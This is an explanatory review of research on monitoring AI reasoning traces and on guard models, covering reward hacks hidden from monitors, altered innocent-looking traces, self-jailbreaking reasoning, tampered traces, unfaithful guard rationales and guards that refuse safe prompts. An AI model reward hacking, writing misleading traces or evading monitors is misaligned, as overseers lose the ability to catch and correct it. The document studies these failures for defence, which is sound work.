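The same problem can affect a much larger test. *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) examines Terminal Wrench, a collection of reward hacks by AI agents. The agents' actions alone revealed about 77% of the hacks. A monitor that reads the traces can therefore score well overall mainly on cases where it didn't need them. The other 23% are the cases that justify reading traces, and Shiromani and Richter recommend reporting accuracy on those separately.

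### How innocent-looking reasoning sways a monitor

*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, Science News, September 2026) describes research showing that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to misbehaviour. Shiromani and Richter found this weakness in the 23% of hacks that the actions didn't reveal. When they altered the traces to look innocent, the monitor missed most of those hacks, but its overall detection rate fell by only about 25 percentage points. The effect was much smaller when they had live agents carry out new hacks, and the monitor still caught 13 of the 16 less obvious ones.

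Researchers had deliberately made those traces look innocent, but a monitor responds to the text it is given, and a model can write reassuring text without any plan to deceive. In the null-character analysis, DeepSeek-14B made a technical mistake and explained it coherently, and the jury accepted the explanation. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to deceive the jury. Li and colleagues do not attribute all of the jury's errors to accepting plausible explanations, and its harsh grades for sound analyses suggest that there were other causes too.

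Duzan and Stickland also found traces that mentioned the irrelevant detail and explicitly dismissed it, although it had still shifted the model's rating. These traces accounted for a significant part of the drop in detection when the researchers added instructions to the prompt. A search for the detail would find it in these traces, but a monitor that accepts the dismissal will wrongly conclude that the detail had no effect.

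The shop could run into this with an ordinary refund. Its policy allows refunds only to the original card, but the assistant might write that the customer's old card has probably expired, that the policy exists to prevent fraud, and that a refund to the new card is within its spirit. The argument is reasonable enough that it might persuade a monitor to approve the refund, even though the assistant has hidden nothing.

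Telling the monitor to be more suspicious may not help much. Shiromani and Richter warned their monitors about the altered traces, and those that read only the trace recovered little of what they had lost. Of the defences they tested, only information from outside the trace helped substantially. In the shop's case, that information would be the card number in the order record, which stays the same no matter how good the argument for ignoring it is.

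### Tasks where reading the trace isn't enough

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built a testbed of nine tasks for cases where reading a trace tends to fail (*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, 2026). Most involve predicting what a model will do next, detecting whether a change to the prompt affected it, or identifying a statistical property of its response. An earlier version, *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, had five tasks: predicting when a model would stop reasoning, detecting self-destructive behaviour, identifying sycophancy, flagging unusual answers, and estimating how uncertain the model would be if it had to answer immediately.

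On the nine tasks, leading language models often did no better than chance as monitors, even with optimised prompts. Human reviewers often did no better. These results show that replacing a model with a person isn't a dependable fix, though they don't describe monitoring in general, because the researchers chose the tasks for their difficulty.

The researchers also tried activation probes, methods that count how often certain terms appear in the trace, and an AI agent with tools for examining a model's internals. Classifiers trained for one narrow purpose did best on some tasks, the agent on others, and ordinary monitors on still others. A combination of all the methods beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks.

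Comparing methods can also help locate a failure. A program that counts words in a trace has no more evidence than a person reading it. If the program reliably beats the reader, the information was in the text and the reader missed it, perhaps because it lay in how often the model wrote "wait" rather than in any one sentence. A successful probe doesn't show that the information was in the text, because it reads activations and may pick up something the model never wrote down. If every method fails, the information may be missing, or nobody may have found the right way to extract it.

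The researchers judged the methods mainly on cases that differed from the training examples, because good results on similar cases often came from shortcuts in the data. For example, a classifier trained on the shop's lamp refunds from last year might appear to detect improper refunds when it has instead learned which lamps customers return most often. The shop would discover this only by testing the classifier on refunds for other products.

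## Can guard models judge the reasoning of the model they guard?

Developers train most guard models on prompts and finished answers. A reasoning trace is longer and messier than an answer and contains many ideas the model later drops. A guard that does well on answers may therefore do badly on traces, but leaving traces unchecked also has drawbacks.

### What a check on the answer misses

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant for another customer's home address. The assistant looks up the order, writes in its trace, "The address is [address], but I can't share personal data," and then refuses the request. A check on the answer finds nothing wrong, but the trace contains the address. This matters if the shop shows traces to customers, keeps them in a log that many employees can open, or passes them to another program. Customers of the three largest providers never receive the raw trace,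 so the risk falls mainly on the providers and on anyone who runs an open model.

The model might instead write in its trace, "Sharing this would breach our privacy policy, but the customer probably wants to send a gift," and then give the address in its answer. A good check on the answer could catch this, but only after the model has written the answer. A check on the trace could catch it sooner, as long as the guard doesn't pass the trace just because it mentions the policy.

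*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) reports this second pattern in many open models trained to reason about math or code. The traces justified helping with harmful requests, often by assuming good intentions the user had never mentioned. In more than 85% of these cases, the trace had correctly identified the request as harmful. When Yong and Bach asked the models whether the same requests were safe, the models called them unsafe 95% to 99% of the time. Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to one model's training data raised its refusal rate above 95%. Developers can therefore fix much of this, but a shop that downloads an open model can't assume its developer has.

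### How the TRACE benchmark works

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) reports the broadest test of guard models on traces, in which 18 models judged the same set of prompts, traces and answers.

The 1,993 prompts, in English and Chinese, came from two public collections. The unsafe prompts, 57% of the total, came from S-Eval, which covers nine kinds of risk and includes prompts disguised with ten attack strategies. The safe ones came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

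Four small models then responded to the prompts: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B, and a copy of each edited to stop it refusing. Four responses per prompt could have produced 7,972 sets of prompt, trace and answer. Wu and colleagues kept 5,000 after removing those with a missing trace or answer. They had capped responses at 6,000 tokens, so the removed sets may include some of the longest traces.

Three larger models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi K2.5) labelled each prompt, trace and answer as safe or unsafe and quoted the words that justified the label. Wu and colleagues used the majority label and kept a quotation only if it matched the text exactly and came from a model that had voted with the majority. If no quotation met both conditions, people labelled that item again. In the final labels, 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers were unsafe, but an unsafe trace didn't always lead to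 an unsafe answer.

### Guards score lowest on traces

Wu and colleagues scored the guards with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of a guard's flags that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of unsafe items that it flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The best guard on traces was Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B, with a precision of 82.3% and a recall of 86.4%, for an F1 of 84.3%.

| Guard model | Prompts | Traces | Answers |
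|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| Octopus-14B | 82.6% | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 87.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 59.6% | 69.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% |
| Average of all 18 | 75.8% | 66.3% | 70.5% |

Fourteen of the 18 guards did best on prompts, next best on answers and worst on traces. WildGuard dropped the most, scoring almost 27 points lower on traces than on prompts. A team that picked it for its results on prompts would badly overestimate how well it judges reasoning.

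The guards' average F1 of 66.3% on traces is only slightly better than the score of about 63% that a guard would get by flagging every trace, since 46% of the traces were unsafe. Six of the 18 guards scored below that baseline. The baseline for answers is similar, at about 62%, so the guards' lower scores on traces reflect a real difference in difficulty. The baseline for prompts is roughly 70%, which explains part of the guards' higher scores there.

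Even the best guard, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, wrongly flagged 15.8% of the safe traces. At that rate, if 1% of traces in ordinary use were unsafe, only one in 19 of its alarms would be real. It did far worse on traces from heavily disguised prompts, where its F1 was 39%.

### Can a guard point to the evidence?

When a guard flags a trace that runs to several pages, a reviewer needs to know which passage caused the problem. Only four of the 18 guards explain their verdicts: Octopus, gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of YuFeng-XGuard. Wu and colleagues compared the tokens in each explanation with those in the labelling models' quotations:

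$$\text{TokenF1} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared tokens}}{\text{tokens in explanation} + \text{tokens in quotation}}$$

YuFeng-XGuard-8B again did best, but scored only 14.88% on traces, 13.71% on answers and 11.68% on prompts. In one case, Octopus correctly labeled the prompt, trace and answer unsafe, but its explanations didn't identify the unsafe passages.

A guard can find the right passage and still score low, so the best guard's 15% isn't the share of passages it found. Suppose the quotation has 10 tokens and the guard writes a 60-token explanation containing 8 of them. It scores only 16/70, or 23%. A correct explanation in the guard's own words would score even lower. More than half of the traces are also safe, and almost any sentence in a safe trace could serve as evidence of that. Still, the results show that a reviewer can't count on these explanations to quote the evidence. Even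 an exact quotation wouldn't prove that the guard had relied on it, since a guard's written reasoning isn't necessarily faithful, as *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) notes.

### How far to trust labels made by models

Since models made most of the labels, a guard's score partly measures how often it agrees with three other models. Wu and colleagues had people relabel 1,000 cases. Their labels agreed with the benchmark's at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, or roughly 8 disagreements in 100 labels. So YuFeng-XGuard-8B's lead of less than 2 points over PolyGuard-8B on traces might disappear with better labels, but WildGuard's drop of 27 points wouldn't. Wu and colleagues give only one figure for agreement, and agreement on traces alone may be lower.

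The labelling models were given the prompt, trace and answer together, whereas a guard judging a trace was given only the prompt and trace. When a trace was ambiguous, the answer may have determined the label.

The three guards that did best on traces are all built on Qwen models, and one of the labelling models was Qwen3.5-Plus. Wu and colleagues suggest that Qwen models make better guards because they are more capable to begin with. Or the guards may have done well because models from the same family classify similar content as unsafe. Octopus had a further advantage because Alibaba trained it on S-Eval, the source of the unsafe prompts.

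Human labels support the same conclusion, however. In *Reasoning Shield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three safety experts labelled 800 traces and 800 answers from four commercial models. The paper reports results for six moderation tools on three of those models, and every tool did worse on traces than on answers. On output from Grok-3, Llama Guard 4's F1 fell from 44.7% on answers to 29.3% on traces, and the original Llama Guard's fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

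### Training a guard on traces

Guards miss unsafe reasoning partly because traces are long. When Li, Wang and colleagues split 200 traces into pieces of 100 tokens and treated a trace as unsafe if a guard flagged any piece, WildGuard's F1 rose from 63.9% to 85.3% and Llama Guard 4's from 50.7% to 76.7%. The guards could evidently recognise much of the unsafe material but missed it when it was part of a long text that ended safely. Checking every piece is slower, though, and a guard that is given one piece at a time can't connect an intention at the start with a method at the end.

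Trace length doesn't fully explain why the existing tools miss unsafe traces. Among Claude 3.7 Sonnet's shortest traces (up to 128 tokens), the tools caught only 4% to 36% of the unsafe ones. Claude had often presented the material as medical or workplace safety education, and this innocent framing seems to have made the unsafe traces harder for the tools to detect.

Li, Wang and colleagues trained their own guard, ReasoningShield, on 7,000 pairs of prompts and traces from four open models. Three larger models analysed each trace sentence by sentence and rated it safe, potentially harmful or harmful. "Potentially harmful" means the trace hints at a harmful method without giving enough detail to carry it out. Human experts settled the cases where all three models disagreed.

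The guard trained in two stages. It first learned to write an analysis and a rating, using about 4,000 traces on which the three models had agreed. It then trained on about 3,000 traces on which they had disagreed. Each of these came with one analysis that reached the final label and one that didn't, and the training made the guard more likely to produce the first kind. A smaller version trained in both stages reached an F1 of 86.3% on traces, compared with 76.8% for the first stage alone with the same amount of data.

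Experts labelled the 2,200 test traces, some of which came from commercial models that weren't in the training data.

| Guard | Traces from open models | Traces from commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 56.2% | 33.7% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o with Llama Guard 3's instructions | 76.0% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o with ReasoningShield's instructions | 87.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B with ReasoningShield's instructions | 89.0% | 82.5% |
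| ReasoningShield (3B) | 91.8% | 81.4% |

ReasoningShield scored far higher than the guards that hadn't trained on traces, but some of its advantage comes from having learned the test's definition of unsafe. In the table, "potentially harmful" traces count as unsafe, and a guard trained on a narrower policy would miss many of them. GPT-4o gained 12 to 15 points just from better instructions. A fairer comparison is with GuardReasoner, a guard trained to reason about prompts and answers. Its 8B version scored 80.6% on traces, compared with 89.6% for the 3B ReasoningShield. A team that can afford a large model could get most of the benefit by writing clear instructions for reading traces, while training on traces lets a small guard do about as well.

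ReasoningShield's explanations were also useful to reviewers. Human reviewers judged that its analysis identified at least one passage supporting the correct verdict in 89.2% of 120 risky traces. This standard is much looser than Wu and colleagues' word matching, so the two results don't conflict. But the analysis takes time to write. In the researchers' basic setup, ReasoningShield took almost six seconds per trace, compared with about 0.2 seconds for early versions of Llama Guard.

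ReasoningShield also checks only for harmful content. Li, Wang and colleagues exclude agents' misuse of tools, so the guard model isn't designed to detect a plan to refund the wrong card, which contains no dangerous information.

### Predicting the answer from an unfinished trace

If a guard could predict from the trace that an unsafe answer was coming, it could stop the model before it finished. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave open reasoning models harmful requests and compared ways of predicting from the trace whether the final answer would be a refusal. Some methods used the text of the trace, while an activation probe used the model's internal state at the end of each sentence.

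The following results are for s1.1, a 7B model, with complete but short traces. Most answers were unsafe, so F1 here measures how well each method identified the safe ones.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Guessing "safe" at the rate found in the training data | 27.0% |
| ModernBERT, a text classifier trained for this task | 43.6% |
| A classifier that looks for harmful content in the trace | 51.8% |
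| GPT-4.1 nano reading the trace | 52.1% |
| Activation probe | 69.1% |

Looking for harmful content in reasoning traces works poorly, as the two address requests show. The first trace contains the address but leads to a refusal, while the second cites the privacy policy but leads to a breach. Chan and colleagues found many real examples of both kinds.

Seven graduate students in computer science also scored below the probe in a test with 60 cases. Those who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they had learned to rely on irrelevant features such as the length of the trace.

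The probe had the best F1 for all five models in the study, but F1 depends on the threshold each method uses to separate safe from unsafe. On a measure that covers all possible thresholds, a text classifier that checked the trace paragraph by paragraph beat the probe on one DeepSeek model, by 61.1% to 54.2%.

Chan and colleagues tested whether the probe could predict the final answer from only the beginning of each trace. Its F1 rose steadily from about 50% before the trace began to between 75% and 80% at its end. They judge that a probe needs about half the trace to be reliable. The initial 50% is close to what the text methods achieved with complete traces, so some of what the probe detects may be the model's reaction to the request, before any written reasoning.

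A provider could use such a probe to stop a response partway. But the models in this study had no safety training after they learned to reason, and the probe predicted only refusals. It might do better or worse on models with more safety training. A reviewer also can't tell from the probe's output why it made a given prediction.

### Checking the reasoning step by step

A reasoning trace can contain nothing harmful and still reach its conclusion through a bad step. *TraceGuard* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for this problem, aimed mainly at models that someone has tampered with so that they write plausible arguments for a planted conclusion. The guard therefore treats the trace as untrusted.

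It checks whether each step is correct in itself and whether the question and earlier steps support what the step assumes. It labels each step supported or unsupported, identifies the first unsupported one, and then judges the whole trace.

In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a problem requires 813 − 125, but step 3 of the trace changes this to 813 + 125. Step 4 then adds the numbers correctly. A guard that checks only the arithmetic in step 4 will accept it, so the guard has to catch the change in step 3. An early version of TraceGuard missed that change because the surrounding wording looked normal.

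That version had learned only from 4,000 traces with a label on every step. Guo and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the guard for marking the right steps and for giving a verdict that matched its own step labels. Although this training penalised missed attacks more than false alarms, the share of sound traces that a 4B version wrongly flagged fell from 9.1% to 7.0%.

On 4,100 test traces, this version averaged an F1 of 93.5% when a verdict counted as correct only if every step label was also right. Without this training, the larger gpt-oss-20B scored between 32% and 42%, although it did much better at labelling individual steps. GPT-5.6 Terra scored above 99% with instructions alone. The case for the small guard is thus mostly practical, since a company can run it on its own hardware without sending private traces to a provider.

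TraceGuard may not work well on unfamiliar kinds of reasoning. When Guo and colleagues trained the 4B version only on commonsense questions, its strict score on symbolic puzzles was 48 points lower than with the full training. Persistent attackers also managed to get past it with 27% of the tampered traces it had caught at first.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit: TraceGuard can't verify computation that the trace omits or misrepresents. If the shop's assistant grants a refund because of the lawyer but its trace cites only the order's age, every step is supported, so TraceGuard should pass the trace. If the bank's model turns down an applicant because of their neighbourhood and invents a missed payment to justify it, TraceGuard could catch the invented payment by checking the application. But if the applicant really did miss a payment, TraceGuard would find nothing wrong,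 even if the model would have approved the same application from another neighbourhood.

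## Is a guard model's own reasoning a reliable record of its decision?

A guard rationale, the reasoning a guard model writes to support its own verdict, can leave out what produced that verdict. The guard is a language model too, so this can happen just as the shop assistant's trace can leave out the lawyer. Even so, a guard that explains why it blocked a message looks easier to audit than one that returns only "unsafe".

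### How a guard learns to give reasons

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model that later ones are usually compared with. They gave GPT-4o about 127,000 prompts and answers that already had correct labels, such as "harmful" or "refusal", and asked it to write out the reasoning for each example in small steps. GPT-4o saw the labels along with the examples. They then trained Llama models of three sizes to write such steps before the labels.

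In a second stage of training, the guard judged each example several times. When it got some verdicts right and others wrong, training made one of the right outputs, including its rationale, more likely and one of the wrong outputs less likely.

GPT-4o was given the verdict before it wrote any reasons, so the guard learned from justifications of an answer already chosen. The second stage doesn't correct for this because it scores a rationale only by its final label, so a false reason that leads to the right label still scores well.

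Liu, Gao and colleagues nevertheless present the guard as explainable because it ["offers not only a moderation result but also a reasoning process"](S6). To support this, they had three annotators re-examine cases where the guard's verdict disagreed with the original label. The annotators saw the guard's verdicts and explanations, and their agreement rate was 93.8%. With the corrected labels, the 8B guard's F1 on prompts rose from 81.1% to 89.9%, while Llama Guard 3's rose only from 68.5% to 69.4%.

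The explanations may well have helped people find mislabelled data. But the annotators checked only GuardReasoner's apparent errors, so their corrections could only raise its score. Nobody relabelled the same cases without the explanations for comparison. An explanation can also be correct and helpful without being the reason the guard reached its verdict.

### What OpenAI's documentation promises

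OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes open-weight guard models that read a developer's own policy each time they classify something. The online shop could give such a guard its rules on personal data and later change them without retraining the guard. The guard reasons about the policy before giving a label, and the developer can read all of the reasoning.

OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, presents access to the model's raw reasoning as a way to make debugging easier and increase "trust in policy decisions". It says this reasoning is meant for developers and safety practitioners, and advises against showing it to general users. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* does at least warn developers, in a section on "Hallucinated chains of thought", that the reasoning may contain invented material.

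As with Google's trace summaries, debugging is the safer use, because the shop can reword a rule and run the guard again. A rationale is a reason to trust a past decision only if there is evidence that it produced the decision. On the TRACE benchmark, explanations from gpt-oss-safeguard and three other guards rarely quoted the evidence. This matters in practice because OpenAI still promotes the gpt-oss-safeguard models for live systems, and it released ready-made policies for developers to use with them in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

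### When the rationale and the verdict disagree

The easiest fault to spot is a rationale that contradicts the model's verdict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of this. In under-enforcement, the rationale identifies harm but the verdict is "safe". In over-enforcement, the rationale supports allowing the content but the verdict is "unsafe".

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant for another customer's address. The guard model writes that the request seeks personal data, which the policy forbids sharing, but labels the request safe. This is under-enforcement, and the request gets through despite the correct reasoning. Over-enforcement is the opposite error. For example, the guard might describe a question about clearing up a broken bulb as an ordinary safety question but label it unsafe.

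Wang and colleagues treat a guard's work as a chain from the policy $C$ to the rationale $R$ to the verdict $Y$, and score each link from 1 to 10. The policy-grounding score $S_{\text{pg}}$ measures whether the rationale applies the policy correctly to the text. The decision-entailment score $S_{\text{de}}$ measures whether the verdict follows from the rationale. A weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 combines them:

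$$S_{\text{pec}} = \lambda S_{\text{pg}} + (1-\lambda) S_{\text{de}}$$

In the address example, the rationale might get 9 for policy grounding, while the contradictory verdict gets 2 for entailment. With equal weights, the combined score is 5.5, a middling score that hides the contradiction. Wang and colleagues therefore count a contradiction whenever the entailment score alone falls below a threshold.

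The researchers train their guard, ConsisGuard, in two steps. First, they give DeepSeek-R1 the policy and the correct verdict and have it write rationales. They discard the rationales with low combined scores and train the guard on the rest. Second, they identify parts of the network that affect how the guard writes rationales and parts that affect its verdicts. They average the activations in each group, then train the guard to keep these averages, and the difference between them, close to those from highly consistent examples.

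A guard with only basic training on rationales made both kinds of error. Filtering the rationales made them less common, and the second step reduced them further. Wang and colleagues show these declines only in a chart, but they give average scores for the 7B guard:

| Training | F1 on prompts | F1 on answers | Consistency on prompts | Consistency on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 69.9% | 68.1% | 8.02 | 8.42 |
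| Without the filtered rationales | 75.9% | 77.9% | 9.13 | 9.30 |
| Without the second step | 81.1% | 80.8% | 9.11 | 9.09 |
| Both steps | 81.6% | 81.7% | 9.39 | 9.41 |

An average score of 9.41 doesn't rule out frequent contradictions. If every other case scored a perfect 10, cases like the address request, which scored 5.5, could make up 13% of the total. The scores also come from models, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these evaluators may be biased.

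ConsisGuard 7B detected harm only slightly better than GuardReasoner 8B, by 0.8 points of F1 on prompts and 0.4 on answers. Even this gain may come from the underlying model, since ConsisGuard 7B uses Qwen 2.5 and GuardReasoner 8B uses Llama 3.1. When Wang and colleagues applied their method to Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 80.6% on prompts and 80.9% on answers, slightly below GuardReasoner's 80.8% and 81.2%. The main argument for ConsisGuard is therefore its consistency, rather than better detection.

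### Agreement isn't causation

A rationale that is consistent with the verdict is still useful, because a conflict between the two shows a reviewer that something is wrong. But even when they agree, the rationale may be a post-hoc justification, written to match a verdict the guard had already reached.

Suppose a guard has learned to flag messages in broken English because its training data contained many scams written that way. It flags a harmless refund request and writes that the customer is trying to evade the refund policy, which forbids payment to a new card. The rationale cites a real rule and supports the verdict, so it could score well on both of Wang and colleagues' measures, even though the guard flagged the request because of the customer's broken English.

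The table also shows that consistency and accuracy do not always change together. On prompts, the two partly trained guards had almost the same consistency score, but their F1 differed by five points. In another comparison, direct preference optimization, a more common training method, produced a guard with higher consistency than ConsisGuard (9.65 against 9.36 on prompts) but slightly lower F1. Wang and colleagues suggest that such methods can improve consistency on the surface without strengthening the internal connection between rationale and verdict.

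Wang and colleagues' second training step targets that internal connection by moving average activations closer to a reference, which doesn't establish that the rationale determined the verdict on a particular message. They also don't assume that the parts of the network they selected fully explain the guard's behaviour, and they don't report a more direct test, in which they would replace a rationale with one that argues for the opposite verdict and check whether the guard follows it, much as researchers do with other models' traces.

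### A guard that gives no reasons

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, asks whether rationales help a guard reach better verdicts. Na trained some models on GuardReasoner's data to write the rationale and then the verdict, and others to write only the verdict. When Na trained the same model both ways, the examples and training schedule were the same.

| Model | F1 with rationales | F1 with verdicts only |
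|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| T5-base (220 million parameters) | 73.0% | 80.0% |
| ModernBERT-large (395 million parameters) | Not tested | 82.9% |

The Llama comparison is the most informative because the rationales made no measurable difference. Na gives less weight to the result for T5, an older model that may have done badly because of how it generates text.

The last model in the table, LeanGuard, is a classifier that reads the text once and outputs labels, using about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard. It scored slightly higher than GuardReasoner's 1B and 3B versions, which got 82.1% and 82.5%, but lower than the 8B version, for which Liu, Gao and colleagues report 84.1%. Na didn't train an 8B guard only on verdicts, so it's hard to tell whether size or reasoning explains that lead.

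These results conflict with those of Liu, Gao and colleagues, who found that rationales raised a 1B model's F1 from 74.7% to 81.0%. Their model without rationales seems to have been unusually weak. It scored 68.1% at recognising refusals, about 20 points below a model they trained on just one of the same datasets. Na's version without rationales did not have this weakness, so the earlier gain may come more from a poor baseline than from reasoning.

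Na suggests that LeanGuard may succeed because the benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to help, or because moderation never needed written reasoning. Both could be true. Deciding whether a message is harmful is often a single judgment, and a linear boundary through LeanGuard's internal representations separates most harmful examples from harmless ones. Na expects written reasoning to help more when a policy has several interacting rules or requires looking something up. The shop's refund policy is closer to that, since a guard has to compare dates and cards. LeanGuard's results are therefore a good reason to doubt that rationales help with screening messages, but not to doubt that they help with checking refunds.

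Na also argues that GuardReasoner usually decides before it reasons. When Na had the guard write its rationale several times and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. This is weak evidence, because reliable reasoning that determines the verdict should also produce the same verdict each time.

A second test is more persuasive. Na used a probe on the guard's activations to estimate how strongly it leaned towards "harmful" near the start of the rationale, in the middle and at the verdict. The probe's confidence was about 0.67 both at the start and at the verdict, so the rationale seems to have changed it little. But 0.67 is far from certainty, and an unchanged average could hide individual cases in which the reasoning changed the guard's decision.

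Na still sees some value in a rationale for an operator who has to explain decisions. As a compromise, Na suggests using a fast classifier for every verdict and writing a rationale only when someone asks for one. Because the rationale would be an argument for the verdict written afterwards, nobody could reasonably mistake it for a record of how the classifier decided.

### Reasoning without words

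Other guards keep the extra computation but don't write out their reasoning. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) first trained a guard called CoLaGuard to write out GuardReasoner's rationales. They then replaced the written steps one at a time with internal steps, in which the model feeds its own activations back in as input, and finally removed any text left from the longer rationales. The finished guard takes six internal steps and outputs only the labels.

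CoLaGuard 8B and the 8B GuardReasoner that Sai and colleagues compared it with both had an average F1 of 83.8%. CoLaGuard took 0.34 seconds per query instead of 4.4, and generated about 13 tokens instead of 289. Its internal steps do seem to help, since its score fell to 80.9% when the researchers ran it without them. But they had trained it to use six steps, so some of the drop may come from running it differently from how it was trained.

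An auditor can't read any of those steps. Sai and colleagues acknowledge that CoLaGuard may inherit biases from the rationales it learned from, and that these may be harder to detect than in a guard that writes out its reasoning. If CoLaGuard has learned to distrust broken English, it writes no rationale that might reveal this bias or conceal it by giving a more acceptable reason, so an auditor at least knows that the evidence is missing.

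*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-Guard, a newer design that also tries to give the auditor something to read. Its internal reasoning has three parts: a case for the prompt being safe, a case for its being unsafe, and a comparison. The guard outputs its verdict and the phrases it flags as unsafe. If someone asks for an explanation, a separate component turns the internal state for each part into text.

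That text comes after the verdict and never feeds back into it, so it can't have caused the verdict. It could still be informative, because the component that writes it works from the same internal state the guard used to decide. But Islam and colleagues trained the component to reproduce the written reasoning of another guard, the teacher, and one of their main measures of success is how closely the text matches it. A close match shows that the text resembles what the teacher would have written, which doesn't establish that LR-Guard reached its verdict for those reasons.

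### A verdict computed from rules

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the final decision away from the language model. A person first writes the policy as rules in ProbLog, a programming language for reasoning with uncertain facts. One rule might be that an assistant has refused too much if it refuses a harmless request.

When a request and a draft answer come in, a language model estimates each fact separately. The guard asks it, for instance, whether the answer is a refusal, and compares the probabilities it gives to the words "True" and "False". If these are $q^T$ and $q^F$, the probability of the fact is

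$$\hat{p} = \frac{q^T}{q^T + q^F}$$

ProbLog then applies the rules. If any rule for unsafe help comes out above 0.5, the guard recommends refusing or rewriting the answer. Otherwise, if a rule for excessive refusal is above 0.5, it recommends answering helpfully. If neither applies, it recommends keeping the draft.

In one test, a user asked how to blow up a balloon and the model drafted a refusal. The language model gave a probability of 0.867 that the draft was a refusal and 0.621 that the context was harmless. The product is about 0.54, which is above 0.5, so the guard recommended a helpful answer. An auditor can check this calculation, and it is the one that produced the recommendation. There is no such assurance that a written rationale from GuardReasoner or ConsisGuard produced the decision it accompanies.

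Another example shows where the assurance ends. A user asked how to get hold of someone else's official record. The language model put the probability that the request was harmful at only 0.060, and the probability that the draft gave harmful instructions at 0.107. The rules combined these into a 0.006 probability of unsafe help, so the guard kept the draft. Chatterji and colleagues trace the failure to the estimates, since the rules worked correctly on the numbers they received. They propose adding facts about whether the record belongs to a third party and whether the user has permission. (They also point out that the final answer only directed the user to the appropriate government office, which is arguably safe.)

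The auditor therefore knows which estimate to question, but not why the language model chose 0.060. Chatterji and colleagues warn that these probabilities are uncalibrated, so facts rated 0.6 may not be true 60% of the time. A second gap comes at the end, where a language model writes the final answer and may not follow the recommendation.

They compared PL-Guard with three alternatives on 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, using another language model to grade the final answers:

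| Method | Safe prompts refused or unnecessarily limited | Unsafe prompts given harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 2.0% | 22.0% |
| Policy included in the prompt | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| Language model as judge | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 0.5% |

PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers than the judge but mishandled 23 more safe prompts. Both took roughly 30 seconds per example. A company might accept that tradeoff for dangerous requests and reject it for customer service. These results come from one benchmark and one model.

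### What each guard leaves for an auditor

Suppose a customer complains that the shop's guard blocked a harmless message, and an auditor wants to know why.

| Guard | What the auditor can read | How it relates to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, ConsisGuard | A rationale | The guard wrote it before the verdict, but it may not have affected the verdict |
| LeanGuard | The labels and their probabilities | They give the verdict without a reason |
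| CoLaGuard | The labels | The reasoning stays in the activations |
| LR-Guard | Unsafe phrases and, on request, a reconstruction | The reconstruction comes after the verdict |
| PL-Guard | The estimated facts, the rules and their results | They produce the recommendation, but the estimates have no explanation |

PL-Guard leaves the best record of its decisions if the operator can write its policy as rules. A written rationale is more useful as a source of claims to check than as a record. If the rationale mentions a threat in the message, an auditor can look for it. If there is no threat, the auditor has found an error, whether or not that claim caused the verdict.

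With any of these guards, the auditor can also correct the customer's English and run the guard again to see whether the decision changes. This is easiest with a guard like LeanGuard, which takes little compute and doesn't generate a new rationale each time, so one run of each version is enough.

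## How does a visible trace produce false confidence?

Suppose the shop's manager opens the trace behind a disputed refund. The trace reads like careful work, the monitor raised no alarm, and the monitor did well when its developer tested it. The manager could still be misled in four ways:

- taking a readable trace for an explanation of the decision
- taking a trace with nothing suspicious in it as proof that the session was harmless
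- assuming that the monitor does as well on the shop's sessions as it did in its test
- assuming that the monitor reads every session.

### Taking a readable trace for an explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that AI researchers make this mistake routinely. For an explanation to be faithful, they require that its steps influence the answer, that it include all the important causes, and that its reasoning be sound. They collect evidence, much of it from hint tests, that real traces fall short of these conditions. They suspect the architecture is the cause, because a network computes many things in parallel and a text can describe only one line of reasoning at a time.

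One of their examples comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computations as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with a rough lookup like "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. This explanation didn't match the computation, but the model gave it afterwards, so it isn't a trace. The soundness condition is also doubtful, because a trace that accurately records a mistake is still faithful.

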